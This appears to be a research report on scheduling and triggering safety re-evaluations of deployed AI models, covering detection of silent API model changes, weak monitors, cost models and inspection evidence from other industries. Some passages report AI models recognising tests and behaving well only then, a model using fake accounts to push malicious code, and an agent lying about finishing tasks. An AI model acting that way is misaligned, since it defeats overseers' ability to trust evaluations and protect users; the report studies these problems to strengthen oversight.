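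They compared this method with two others on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Accuracy score | Yearly cost of hourly tests on one model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
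| Comparing the text of the answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Comparing the probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The cheapest method was also the most sensitive. It could reliably detect the removal of 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions could do so only when about 6% were removed, and the text comparison only when 50% were. All three had trouble detecting a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than ordinary training does.

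Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 live services from ten providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They needed a strict threshold because they ran the equivalent of about 375,000 hourly tests, and at the 5% level they could have expected nearly 19,000 false alarms. Even so, nobody knows how many of the 37 changes were real. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply.

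Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach return token probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a way to detect model changes without them. They look for short prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same answer. The researchers record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later send each prompt three more times to see whether the mix of answers has changed.

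This method scored 0.90 on a similar set of altered models and cost about $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The best alternative that also used only the text of the answers scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers found usable prompts for 78% of the 131 services they tried.

They also prove that no test of this kind can avoid both false alarms and misses. An unchanged model might give the same answer every time by chance, just as a fair coin can land heads three times in a row. With three answers from before and three from after, the chances of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 6%. With ten answers from each period, that minimum falls to about 0.05%.

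A live trial checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, the replacement of one Mistral model with another. To filter out brief fluctuations, the trial counted a change only if the answers were stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days afterwards. That rule would have excluded the 56.5-hour fault in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

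Another approach uses text that customers already collect. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the linguistic features of a model's output from two periods, using a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It could also detect changes caused by subtle malicious instructions in the input. But if the text comes from ordinary use, a change in what people ask could look like a change in the model.

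All these methods detect differences without showing whether they matter. One of the 37 suspected changes probably only affected how the service turned tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. The methods can also miss important changes. If a company's separate filter for biological weapons questions breaks, the model will probably still answer "x" as before. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their 2025 method to decide when to run a more thorough investigation. Hourly tests with that method cost about 14 cents a year, which makes it an attractive light check, but it can't replace tests of dangerous behaviour.

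Providers could also defeat outside monitoring by recognising the test prompts and answering them consistently. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter. This would make single-token tests impossible there, but they did not establish why OpenAI made the change. A developer testing its own model has full access and could run the same checks without these difficulties.

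### When the monitor itself is weak

The calculations so far assume that a monitor can recognise bad behaviour. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers questioned whether Anthropic's methods could do so (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the company was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the models' training.

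The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

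If a monitor often misses problems, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has developed a serious problem. If the monitor would detect such a problem 90% of the time and raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would detect the problem 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%, so a company that relies on this monitor to trigger re-evaluation learns little from a year without alarms.

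Monitors can also have gaps that go unnoticed for months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content, for eleven months. The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A quarterly test that covered the gap would have found it within three months, so this case is some of the better evidence for testing safeguards on fixed dates.

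The same commentary reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of a model's ability to do AI research have saturated, meaning scores are too near the top to show further improvement. A trigger based on such a score may never fire, even if the models have already crossed the early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators check whether monitors cover the important activity and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews the flags properly. A weakness at any stage limits the whole system. If a monitor covers 90% of activity and flags 80% of the harm it sees, and staff act on 70% of those flags, the company will act on only about half the harm.

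A company can estimate these figures by planting known examples of bad behaviour and counting how many lead to action. If staff act on all 60 planted examples, the company can use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than about 5% of similar cases. But real cases may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the true miss rate could be higher.

A good result can be hard to interpret because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, or misbehave without a monitor noticing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in tests, but that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained or more aware of being tested. In March, METR (2026) had already doubted how sensitive Anthropic's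 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were, partly because of test awareness. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model that recognizes tests and behaves well only during them can pass every quarterly test, so this problem weakens scheduled tests as much as those triggered by a signal. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests that companies publish. She argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

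Combining scheduled tests with monitoring protects less than it appears to when both miss the same problems. If each misses 10% of problems for unrelated reasons, only 1% will get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% will. A company therefore gains more from a scheduled test that works differently from its monitor. If an AI grader reads the transcripts all year, for example, people could use the scheduled round to investigate a random sample of agents' work in depth, including what the agents actually changed on the company's systems.

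## What each policy costs

A fair comparison of policies has to count both what the company pays for tests and monitoring and the harm that undetected failures may cause to its users and the public. The figures for the company in the first half of this section are invented.

### The best interval for a schedule

Suppose hidden failures start r times a year and each causes harm worth h a year until someone finds it. A full re-evaluation costs c, and the company runs one every T years. It then pays c/T a year for testing. Each failure lasts half an interval on average, so the harm comes to rhT/2 a year, and the total is:

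$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{rhT}{2}$$

A longer interval saves on testing but lets failures last longer. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rh}} \qquad C(T^*) = \sqrt{2crh}$$

In *New Approximate Solutions per Unit of Time for Periodically Checked Systems*, Rodrigues Dias (2006) credits this interval to a 1979 paper by Nakagawa and Yasui, and the underlying problem to Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (1963).

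Suppose a full re-evaluation costs a company $0.2 million, and its model develops a hidden failure once every two years on average (r = 0.5). While a failure lasts, it causes an average of $10 million of harm a year, as it would if criminals capable of $100 million of damage tried the model about once every ten years. The best interval between re-evaluations is then 0.283 years, or 3.4 months, at a cost of $1.41 million a year.

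| Time between re-evaluations | Testing, $ million a year | Harm, $ million a year | Total, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.40 | 0.21 | 2.61 |
| 2 months | 1.20 | 0.42 | 1.62 |
| 3.4 months | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.65 |
| 12 months | 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.70 |

The total cost barely changes near the best interval, so the company doesn't need precise inputs. If failures were twice as common as it thought, its 3.4-month schedule would cost only 6% more than the ideal one.

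The shape of the hazard rate doesn't matter much either. Rodrigues Dias tried a slightly refined version of the formula on systems whose hazard rates rose, fell, stayed flat or followed a bathtub curve, and the cost was never more than about 1% above the minimum. This helps with AI models, since nobody knows which curve they follow. For a company with no idea how often failures occur, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax schedule, which minimizes the worst possible cost.

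The formula assumes that every re-evaluation finds every failure and that the company repairs each one immediately. It leaves out the cost of repairs, which the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* includes, and the cost of testing known updates before release, which a sensible company would do under any policy.

### Adding a monitor

The company could instead buy a monitor for $0.3 million a year. The monitor catches 70% of failures, always two weeks after they start, and raises two false alarms a year. Every alarm, real or false, leads to a full re-evaluation. The model stays in service for two years, so an undetected failure lasts one year on average.

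The table compares three policies. Under the combined policy, the scheduled backstop test comes about every six months instead of every 3.4 months, because it only has to find the failures that the monitor misses.

| Cost, $ million a year | Schedule | Triggers alone | Triggers with a backstop date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Re-evaluations after false alarms | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
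| Re-evaluations after real alarms | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Re-evaluations on fixed dates | 0.71 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Harm before the monitor catches a failure | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harm from all other failures | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.39 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 1.41 | 2.40 | 1.68 |

Triggers alone do badly because the monitor misses 30% of failures. Adding a backstop date removes most of that harm, but the company then pays for monitoring, false alarms and scheduled tests. On these figures, the combination beats the schedule alone only if there are fewer than about 0.7 false alarms a year.

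However, the table is unfair to triggers because it is based on the unstated assumption that a re-evaluation after an alarm finds only the failure that caused the alarm. If the company repeats its complete safety assessment, and that assessment finds every failure, then a re-evaluation after a false alarm will also find any failure the monitor has missed. With about 2.35 re-evaluations a year at random moments, a missed failure lasts about four months on average instead of a year.

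A company could also respond to alarms with a narrow investigation, which should cost less than a full re-evaluation. The next table shows how much difference this makes.

| Response to an alarm | Schedule, $ million a year | Triggers alone, $ million a year | Triggers with a backstop date, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds only the cause of the alarm, at full price | 1.41 | 2.40 | 1.68 |
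| Finds only the cause of the alarm, at a quarter of the price | 1.41 | 2.05 | 1.33 |
| Repeats the whole assessment and finds every failure | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.40 |

In the last row, the three policies cost almost the same, and the combination remains cheaper than the schedule with up to about two false alarms a year. The combination's backstop date falls about eight months after the latest re-evaluation of any kind. The schedule's figure is slightly too high because it includes an unnecessary test on the day the model retires. Without that test, it is $1.31 million. The inputs are guesses, so differences this small mean little.

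The result suggests that when an alarm goes off, a company should either do a cheap investigation of the alarm or repeat the whole evaluation. Paying for a full re-evaluation and then looking only for the cause of the alarm is the worst option.

### When the tests miss things

If each scheduled test has only a chance p of finding a failure, the failure lasts T(1/p − 1/2) on average, where T is the time between tests. The company should therefore test more often. With p at 50%, the best schedule has a test every two months and costs $2.45 million a year.

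Suppose the monitor shows staff where to look, so they still find the fault behind every real alarm, but each response costs the full price and finds nothing else. Triggers alone still cost $2.40 million, slightly less than the schedule. Combining triggers with a backstop date every three and a half months costs $2.25 million. The combination becomes cheaper than the schedule once the chance of finding a failure drops below about two thirds. Weak tests therefore strengthen the case for monitoring, provided the monitor detects failures the tests would miss.

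They strengthen the case for better tests even more. Raising p from 50% to 90% would cut the cost of the schedule from $2.45 million to $1.56 million a year. That saving is larger than the company would get from switching between dates and triggers, and it could spend more than $0.8 million a year on improving its tests and still save money.

These figures again assume that each test has a fresh chance of finding a failure the last one missed. In *Cost effective scheduling of imperfect inspections in systems with hidden failures*, Levitin, Xing and Huang (2019) study a harsher case, in which a hidden fault leaves the system running but can be followed by a failure that destroys it.

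### Harm that nobody can price

The ranking changes again when the harm is very large. If h is $1 billion a year instead of $10 million, the formula gives a full re-evaluation every ten days, at a total cost of about $14 million a year. Triggers alone would cost between $65 million and $164 million a year, depending on whether responses to alarms find other failures. The schedule's cost rises with the square root of the harm because the company can test more often as the harm grows. With triggers alone, the company can't make that adjustment, so the cost rises almost in proportion to the harm.

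A test every ten days would usually find a failure before the monitor in the example did, so the monitor would be of little use. But a full re-evaluation every ten days isn't practical, because a single bottleneck assessment can take longer than that.

Any value of h would be made up for something like help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. A company can instead limit the share of time a safeguard may be broken. If the limit is 1% and failures start once every two years, it must test every 15 days (T = 2 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.04 years). Full re-evaluations on that schedule would cost $5 million a year. Triggers alone could not meet the limit, because even the failures the monitor catches would leave safeguards broken 1.3% of the time.

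A light check of only that safeguard would be far cheaper. At $500 a run, a check every 15 days would cost about $12,000 a year, and a daily check about $180,000. The daily check would keep the safeguard from being broken more than 0.1% of the time, as long as it could detect the failure and staff repaired it the same day. Catastrophic harm is therefore a good argument for frequent, cheap tests of a few safeguards on fixed dates, but a weaker one for repeating the full assessment every few weeks.

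### What monitoring saves in industry

Factories have data on this choice, though less than the figures in maintenance guides suggest. The usual comparison is between preventive maintenance, which follows fixed dates or hours of use, and predictive maintenance, which depends on measurements such as vibration and temperature.

*An Advanced Maintenance Approach* (2022), a guide from PNNL, a US government laboratory, gives the often-quoted figure that predictive maintenance costs 8 to 12% less than preventive maintenance, but cites no study beside it. Elsewhere, the guide compares maintenance costs per unit of engine power, and those percentages imply a saving of 40%. That comparison comes from a 2010 government handbook, which PNNL also prepared. A reader can't trace either figure from the guide to an original measurement.

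Other estimates vary even more. In *The Costs and Benefits of Advanced Maintenance in Manufacturing*, a review for the US standards agency NIST, Thomas (2018) found reported reductions in maintenance cost ranging from 15% to 98%. In *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, Thomas and Weiss cite a 1988 book and a 2008 literature review for such reductions. Both sources are about "total productive maintenance", a much broader programme for running a factory, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of basing maintenance on measurements instead of dates. Thomas and Weiss add that much of the economic literature consists of case studies, personal insights and other anecdotes.

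A survey of 71 American manufacturers provides better data. The analysis excluded the half that relied most on waiting for machines to break, then split the rest by how much they relied on predictive maintenance. The firms that used more of it had 18.5% less unplanned downtime and 87.3% fewer defects than those that relied more on scheduled maintenance. But each group had only about 18 firms, and firms that buy sensors may also have newer machines or better managers. The survey is reasonable evidence that monitoring is associated with better results, but it can't show how much of the difference monitoring caused.

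Starting to monitor can also raise costs at first. According to PNNL, NASA spent $15 million over three years on equipment, software, training and staff for a programme that combined scheduled maintenance with monitoring. Maintenance work increased as the new measurements revealed faults, then gradually fell. A study commissioned by NASA estimated the payback time at 1.75 to 2.2 years. An AI company that installs its first good monitor will probably have a similar burst of extra work, which wouldn't prove that the monitor is too sensitive.

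Savings figures from machine maintenance, even if accurate, would probably overstate what companies could save by skipping unnecessary AI re-evaluations. Thomas cites an estimate that up to half of preventive maintenance in manufacturing is unnecessary. Cancelling it saves parts and labour, and can also keep machines running, because equipment can be out of service during maintenance. EPRI devotes a chapter to balancing this downtime against the reliability that maintenance is meant to add. A company can test one copy of a model while other copies serve the public, so skipping an unnecessary re-evaluation saves only the cost of the re-evaluation.

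### What AI evaluations cost

Published prices for AI tests mostly cover computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for a single run of various tests. The tests measure ability rather than safety, but the prices give a rough idea of what an automated test of an AI agent costs.

| Test | What one run covers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 scientific tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
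| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Tasks for a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Costs vary widely because they depend on the model, the software around it and how much text the model is allowed to produce. Spending more doesn't reliably give a better score. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the answers right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%.

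Grading can be a large part of the cost of an evaluation. Running an agent on PaperBench's twenty papers costs about $8,000. Grading the results with a cheap AI grader adds $1,320, but a stronger one would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in total.

One run is often not enough, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. On one customer-service test, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. Testing nine models on nine tests cost the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. Running each test eight times would raise that to about $36,000 per model.

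Hugging Face reports that older tests, which use fixed questions, can be made 100 to 200 times smaller and still rank models in nearly the same order. Tests of agents can be made only 2 to 3.5 times smaller at best. Smaller tests may work less well for re-evaluation, which has to detect a change in one model, because a small set of questions can rank several models correctly and still miss a fault in one of them.

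Expert time is harder to price. Charnock and colleagues give no fees for the three-week visit to Anthropic or the six-day investigation at OpenAI, but they note that such work also takes up company staff time. Standard contracts would save both sides from drafting an agreement for each review, and a dedicated contact at the company could coordinate the work.

The $200,000 in the worked example is plausible if most of it pays for people. Automated tests would cost $36,000, and the remaining $164,000 would pay for about 20 weeks of a specialist's time at an illustrative $8,000 a week. A threat simulation with dozens of novices could cost much more.

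### Whether cheaper tests remove the choice

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model could do it for 0.04 cents a question. The full analysis, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fall about 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches a score, and about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

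If the price of a light check fell 13-fold in a year, the best interval between checks would become about 3.6 times shorter, because it depends on the square root of the price. With the failure rate and harm from the worked example, a $500 check should run about every five days. After the price drop, it should run every day and a half, and the combined cost of checks and harm would fall from about $71,000 to $20,000 a year. These figures assume that the check finds every failure, so the real costs would be higher, but they would still fall. At the lower price, a company can run the check every day and after every change, so it no longer has to choose between a schedule and triggers.

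A 13-fold fall in price is too optimistic for re-evaluation, because most of it comes from switching to newer models that reach the same score for less, and a company can't switch the model it is testing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found only one case in its data of a proprietary model whose price had changed after release. Hardware improvements, which the paper estimates at about 30% a year, should still make an old model somewhat cheaper for its developer to run. The full fall in price applies to the parts of a test that other models do, such as grading replies or playing the user.

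Testing new models may become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, but that running the best model on the same tests cost 3 to 18 times more each year. Newer models are often larger and produce more text before they answer. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a test stayed flat or rose.

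Cheaper computing does little to reduce the cost of expert-led re-evaluation. If the automated tests in the worked example became free, a full re-evaluation would still cost $164,000, and the best interval would shorten only from 3.4 months to 3.1. The price would fall faster if AI took over some of the experts' work, but so far it has been an uneven substitute, as the Hugging Face investigators found.

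Frequent light checks can also create more work for experts. Suppose a daily check raises a false alarm once in every 200 runs, or about 1.8 times a year. If each false alarm led to a full re-evaluation, those re-evaluations would cost about $370,000 a year, twice as much as the daily checks at $500 each. Repeating the light check after each alarm, for another $500, would rule out many false alarms before experts are called in, but it could miss a real fault that comes and goes.

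## Who decides that a re-evaluation is due

A company can work out when a re-evaluation would be worth its cost, but someone still has to order it. The developer may gain a lot by delaying it, especially if a monitoring alarm goes off just before a product launch, and often nobody outside the company can see the alarm.

### Why a developer might wait

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm about a model shortly before a launch, and there is a 10% chance that a serious fault caused it. The fault would do $100 million of harm, but the company would bear only $20 million of that, through compensation and lost customers. A full re-evaluation would cost $200,000, and the resulting launch delay would cost another $5 million. These figures are invented.

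If re-evaluating would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile for society as a whole when:

$$qH > c + d$$

It is worthwhile for the company when:

$$sqH > c + d$$

Here q is the chance of a serious fault, H is the harm, s is the share of the harm that the company bears, c is the price of the re-evaluation and d is the cost of the delay. The expected harm is $10 million, well above the $5.2 million cost of testing and waiting. But the company's share is only $2 million, so it does better to launch. The conflict is worst just before a launch, because if no launch were near, d would be zero and the company would spend $0.2 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million.

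Fines may not be enough to change the decision. The new Illinois law, which only the state's Attorney General can enforce, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even if the company were certain to pay $3 million for ignoring the alarm, it would still be $0.2 million better off launching. Without a fine, it would wait only if it expected to bear more than about half the harm.

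Developers suffer some of the harm from their own failures. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many people at these companies also care about safety for its own sake. But a re-evaluation can come late even when everyone acts in good faith. When the evidence is ambiguous, people who want to launch will find the harmless explanation easier to believe. OpenAI decided to launch the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and at the time it had no clear proof that the model was sycophantic.

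### How a company can bend each policy

A company can define a trigger so loosely that almost no signal has to count. It can also decide that a particular signal doesn't qualify, or investigate so slowly that it launches the model before it finishes. Promises about outside testing leave companies similar discretion. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible".

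Fixed dates leave less room for argument about when a re-evaluation is due, but they give the developer time to prepare for it. If re-evaluations happen only when the developer wants one, it can choose moments when it expects to do well.

In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Levine (2012) explains how this kind of selection can mislead. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, runs a voluntary programme whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average. But a firm needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Levine imagines 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt the programme's methods, which he supposes have no effect. Two years later, some firms' rates will have fallen by chance. Only those firms can join, so the programme will look effective.

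If developers invite evaluators only when they expect good results, the published reviews will look reassuring even if many models have problems. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw from a review before the findings come out. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would make the published reviews even less representative.

### The developers' side

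Developers have good reasons to want a say in the timing. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents them, argues that internal teams know their systems well and that outside assessors can complement but not replace them. Its members decide when to bring in outsiders, and how deep the assessments go, based on what they think will be most informative. A sudden rise in misbehaviour might come from a fault in the model, a stricter grader or a prank spreading among users, and staff who know the system may be able to identify the cause within hours.

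METR's visit to Anthropic supports this argument up to a point. METR described one of the monitoring faults as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. But a METR employee learned enough to find the fault within three weeks, so outsiders can acquire this knowledge if the company gives them access.

Confidentiality is another concern, because visitors may overhear unrelated plans or learn how engineers solve difficult problems. Other fields limit this risk. In patent cases, outside experts read source code on the owner's secured computers, where they cannot take copies and every inspection is logged. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

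Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer aware of such cases may not want a written record of its doubts about a model. If reviews are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on this risk. This is a good argument for imposing the same duty on every large developer.

Surprise visits are also a burden. The evaluators need vetting and equipment, and their attacks on a live monitor can set off false alerts or disrupt real work. The company can label the evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out those alerts, though this takes some coordination.

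These are good reasons to let a developer explain an alarm before anyone else acts on it, but weaker reasons to let the developer make the final decision, because the people who understand the alarm best often also have the most to lose from a delay.

### Random inspections in California

The best evidence that outside inspections improve safety comes from workplaces. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 inspected firms with 409 eligible firms that the agency hadn't chosen. The firms in each pair were in the same industry and region and, where possible, had a similar number of employees.

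The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The improvement lasted for at least five years, the longest period in the study. The researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The random choice matters because inspectors often visit a firm after an accident, and injuries usually fall after a bad period even without an inspection. A developer could likewise credit a re-evaluation with a fall in misbehaviour that would have happened anyway.

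The researchers also avoided the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller records, which makes injuries seem to rise. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. If an AI company starts logging misbehaviour more carefully, its AI could also appear to get worse. A rule that penalizes high counts would discourage careful logging.

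The study suggests that inspectors get firms to fix problems they would otherwise leave alone, even though injuries cost the firms money. That general finding probably applies to AI, but the 9.4% figure does not, because workplace inspectors enforce detailed rules about familiar dangers and the average firm in the study had 34 employees. The study also compared inspection with no inspection, so it does not show that random visits work better than scheduled or triggered ones. It did not measure how firms behave when they know an inspector might come, and that effect on behavior is one of the main reasons to use random checks.

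### Whether surprise matters

Studies comparing announced with unannounced inspections have had conflicting results. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) covers 2,929 announced and 828 unannounced inspections of Finnish meat, fish and dairy plants. Inspectors gave the grade "to be corrected", which means a fault that impairs food safety or misleads customers, at 6.5% of announced inspections and 16.2% of unannounced ones.

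The difference was largest for things that a plant can put right quickly:

| What the inspectors checked | How many times more common serious faults were without notice |
|---|---|
| Display of the last inspection report | 11.7 |
| Hygiene in food storage | 9.2 |
| Staff's working clothes | 7.8 |
| Maintenance of buildings | 3.1 |
| The plant's own sampling and tests | 2.2 |

These inspections were not randomly assigned, and inspectors may have saved surprise visits for plants they distrusted. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out plants that had done badly at their previous inspection.

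Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, ran a trial with 23 Danish public hospitals. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and expected an inspection in the days just before it. At 12 randomly chosen hospitals, the inspectors arrived about three months early. They rated the hospitals on 113 indicators, and about 4% of the ratings fell short in both groups. The share was 0.6 percentage points higher for the surprise visits, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

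This design is better than the Finnish one, but it is a poor guide to what a developer would do before a launch. The hospitals knew that their results would stay private and would not affect their accreditation, so those given notice had no formal reason to prepare. The trial also can't rule out a difference of 2.5 percentage points, which would mean over 50% more faults.

*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) reports on Dutch nursing homes that inspectors visited first without notice and later with it. The surprise visits revealed neither more risks nor different ones, but they gave a better view of residents' care. Announced visits were better for assessing how a home was organised. The researchers also found evidence that surprise visits reduced the burden on the homes, whereas AI developers fear they would increase it. They found only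 three earlier studies on the question. Another review, *Short Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, concluded that there was too little evidence to say which kind of visit works better in health care.

Regulators have expanded surprise inspections without waiting for better evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost always inspected American drug factories without notice but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' warning, according to *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO). Several FDA investigators told GAO that the warning made it harder to see how a factory normally ran. The FDA began a trial of surprise visits in India in March 2022. It was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*, and announced in May 2025 that it would expand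 the visits.

These results suggest that surprise matters most when a bad result has consequences and the fault is easy to hide. An AI company could clear a backlog of unread alerts, tighten a filter or tidy its documents in a week, but it would find it much harder to remove a dangerous ability from a model's weights. Surprise visits are therefore more useful for checking safeguards and monitoring than for testing what a model can do, as long as the evaluators know they are testing the version the company actually uses.

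### Five remedies and one launch

Suppose a company grades 100,000 replies a week and usually finds about 20 in which its model lies about having finished a task. Ten days before launching a shopping agent built on that model, the company finds 40. Chance would produce a count that high less than once in 10,000 weeks. A full re-evaluation would take three weeks and delay the launch by 11 days. The launch manager suspects that the AI grader has become stricter, and proposes to look into it after the launch.

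Writing down a limit in advance would help. If the company decided in January that a doubled rate blocks any launch until it has re-evaluated the model, the manager can't argue in June that the increase is immaterial. But the manager could still leave out a few doubtful replies and get the count down to 39, so the rule has to specify who grades the replies and how, as well as the limit. The rule could also allow a day to check the grader by grading last month's replies again. If they get twice as many bad grades as before, the grader has changed, and the company may not need to delay the launch.

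The company could also have its monitoring software send the alarm to an outside evaluator automatically. The evaluator would then know about the doubled rate before the launch, whatever the manager preferred. The message only needs to include the kind of misbehaviour and the count, which protects users' conversations and most trade secrets. If the alarm goes off too often, though, the evaluator may start to ignore it.

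An evaluator who receives the alarm also has to be able to investigate it. During the pandemic, the FDA inspected a few drug factories by live video, but GAO reports that investigators could see only what the factory chose to show them. The FDA could not penalise a factory for refusing to move the camera. Similarly, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the model involved. An evaluator who disagrees with the manager also needs someone to appeal to. Charnock and colleagues suggest appealing to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government body.

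Requiring the developer to record why a trigger did not apply would make good use of its inside knowledge. For example, a manager who dismissed an alarm because the grader had become stricter would have to write down that reason and sign it. Anyone with access could check the claim in a day by running the old grader on the new replies. Keeping the record takes little work and may make people more careful about dismissing alarms. It does little good if nobody reads it, or if the company's lawyers reduce every entry to the same vague sentence. The outside evaluator could read every entry for the most serious triggers and a random sample of the rest.

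Random spot checks would probably not stop this launch. If evaluators visit four times a year at random moments, the chance of a visit in those ten days is about 10%. But they have an 86% chance of visiting at least once in the following six months, when they could find the ignored alarm in the records. A manager who knows this has a reason to handle the alarm properly, provided the company can't delete the records.

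A backstop date would not stop the launch either, unless it happened to fall just before it. If the last full re-evaluation was two months ago and the longest gap allowed is six months, the next one will come nearly four months after the launch. The date matters more if the monitor never issued an alert or if someone switched the monitor off.

Care homes provide some evidence for scheduled inspections as a backstop. In Ontario, critical incidents prompted three quarters of the inspections in *What Gets Measured Gets Counted*, a study of food and nutrition in care homes. Those inspections were less likely to find problems with food, because inspectors usually looked only at whatever had prompted the visit. Few complaints did not necessarily mean low risk. After Hurricane Ian, residents of American nursing homes with overdue safety inspections were more likely to be hospitalized, though not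 more likely to die, according to *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes*. Badly run homes may also be more likely to have overdue inspections, so this doesn't prove that the delays caused the hospitalizations.

The Finnish data show a weaker link with time. The gaps before inspections that found serious faults were about 6% longer than the gaps before those that found none. Plants with minor faults at one inspection were more likely to have serious ones at the next (16.8%, compared with 5.3% of plants with a clean record). An AI company could similarly shorten its backstop interval after any evaluation round that finds small problems.

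For this launch, the written limit, the automatic notice and the recorded reason work best together because all three take effect within the ten days. Spot checks and the backstop date protect against a company that has a poor monitor or doesn't follow its own rules. The backstop works only if the person responsible for the launch cannot postpone it, since the pressure to postpone will be greatest when it falls in launch week.

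### What developers and laws had adopted by late 2026

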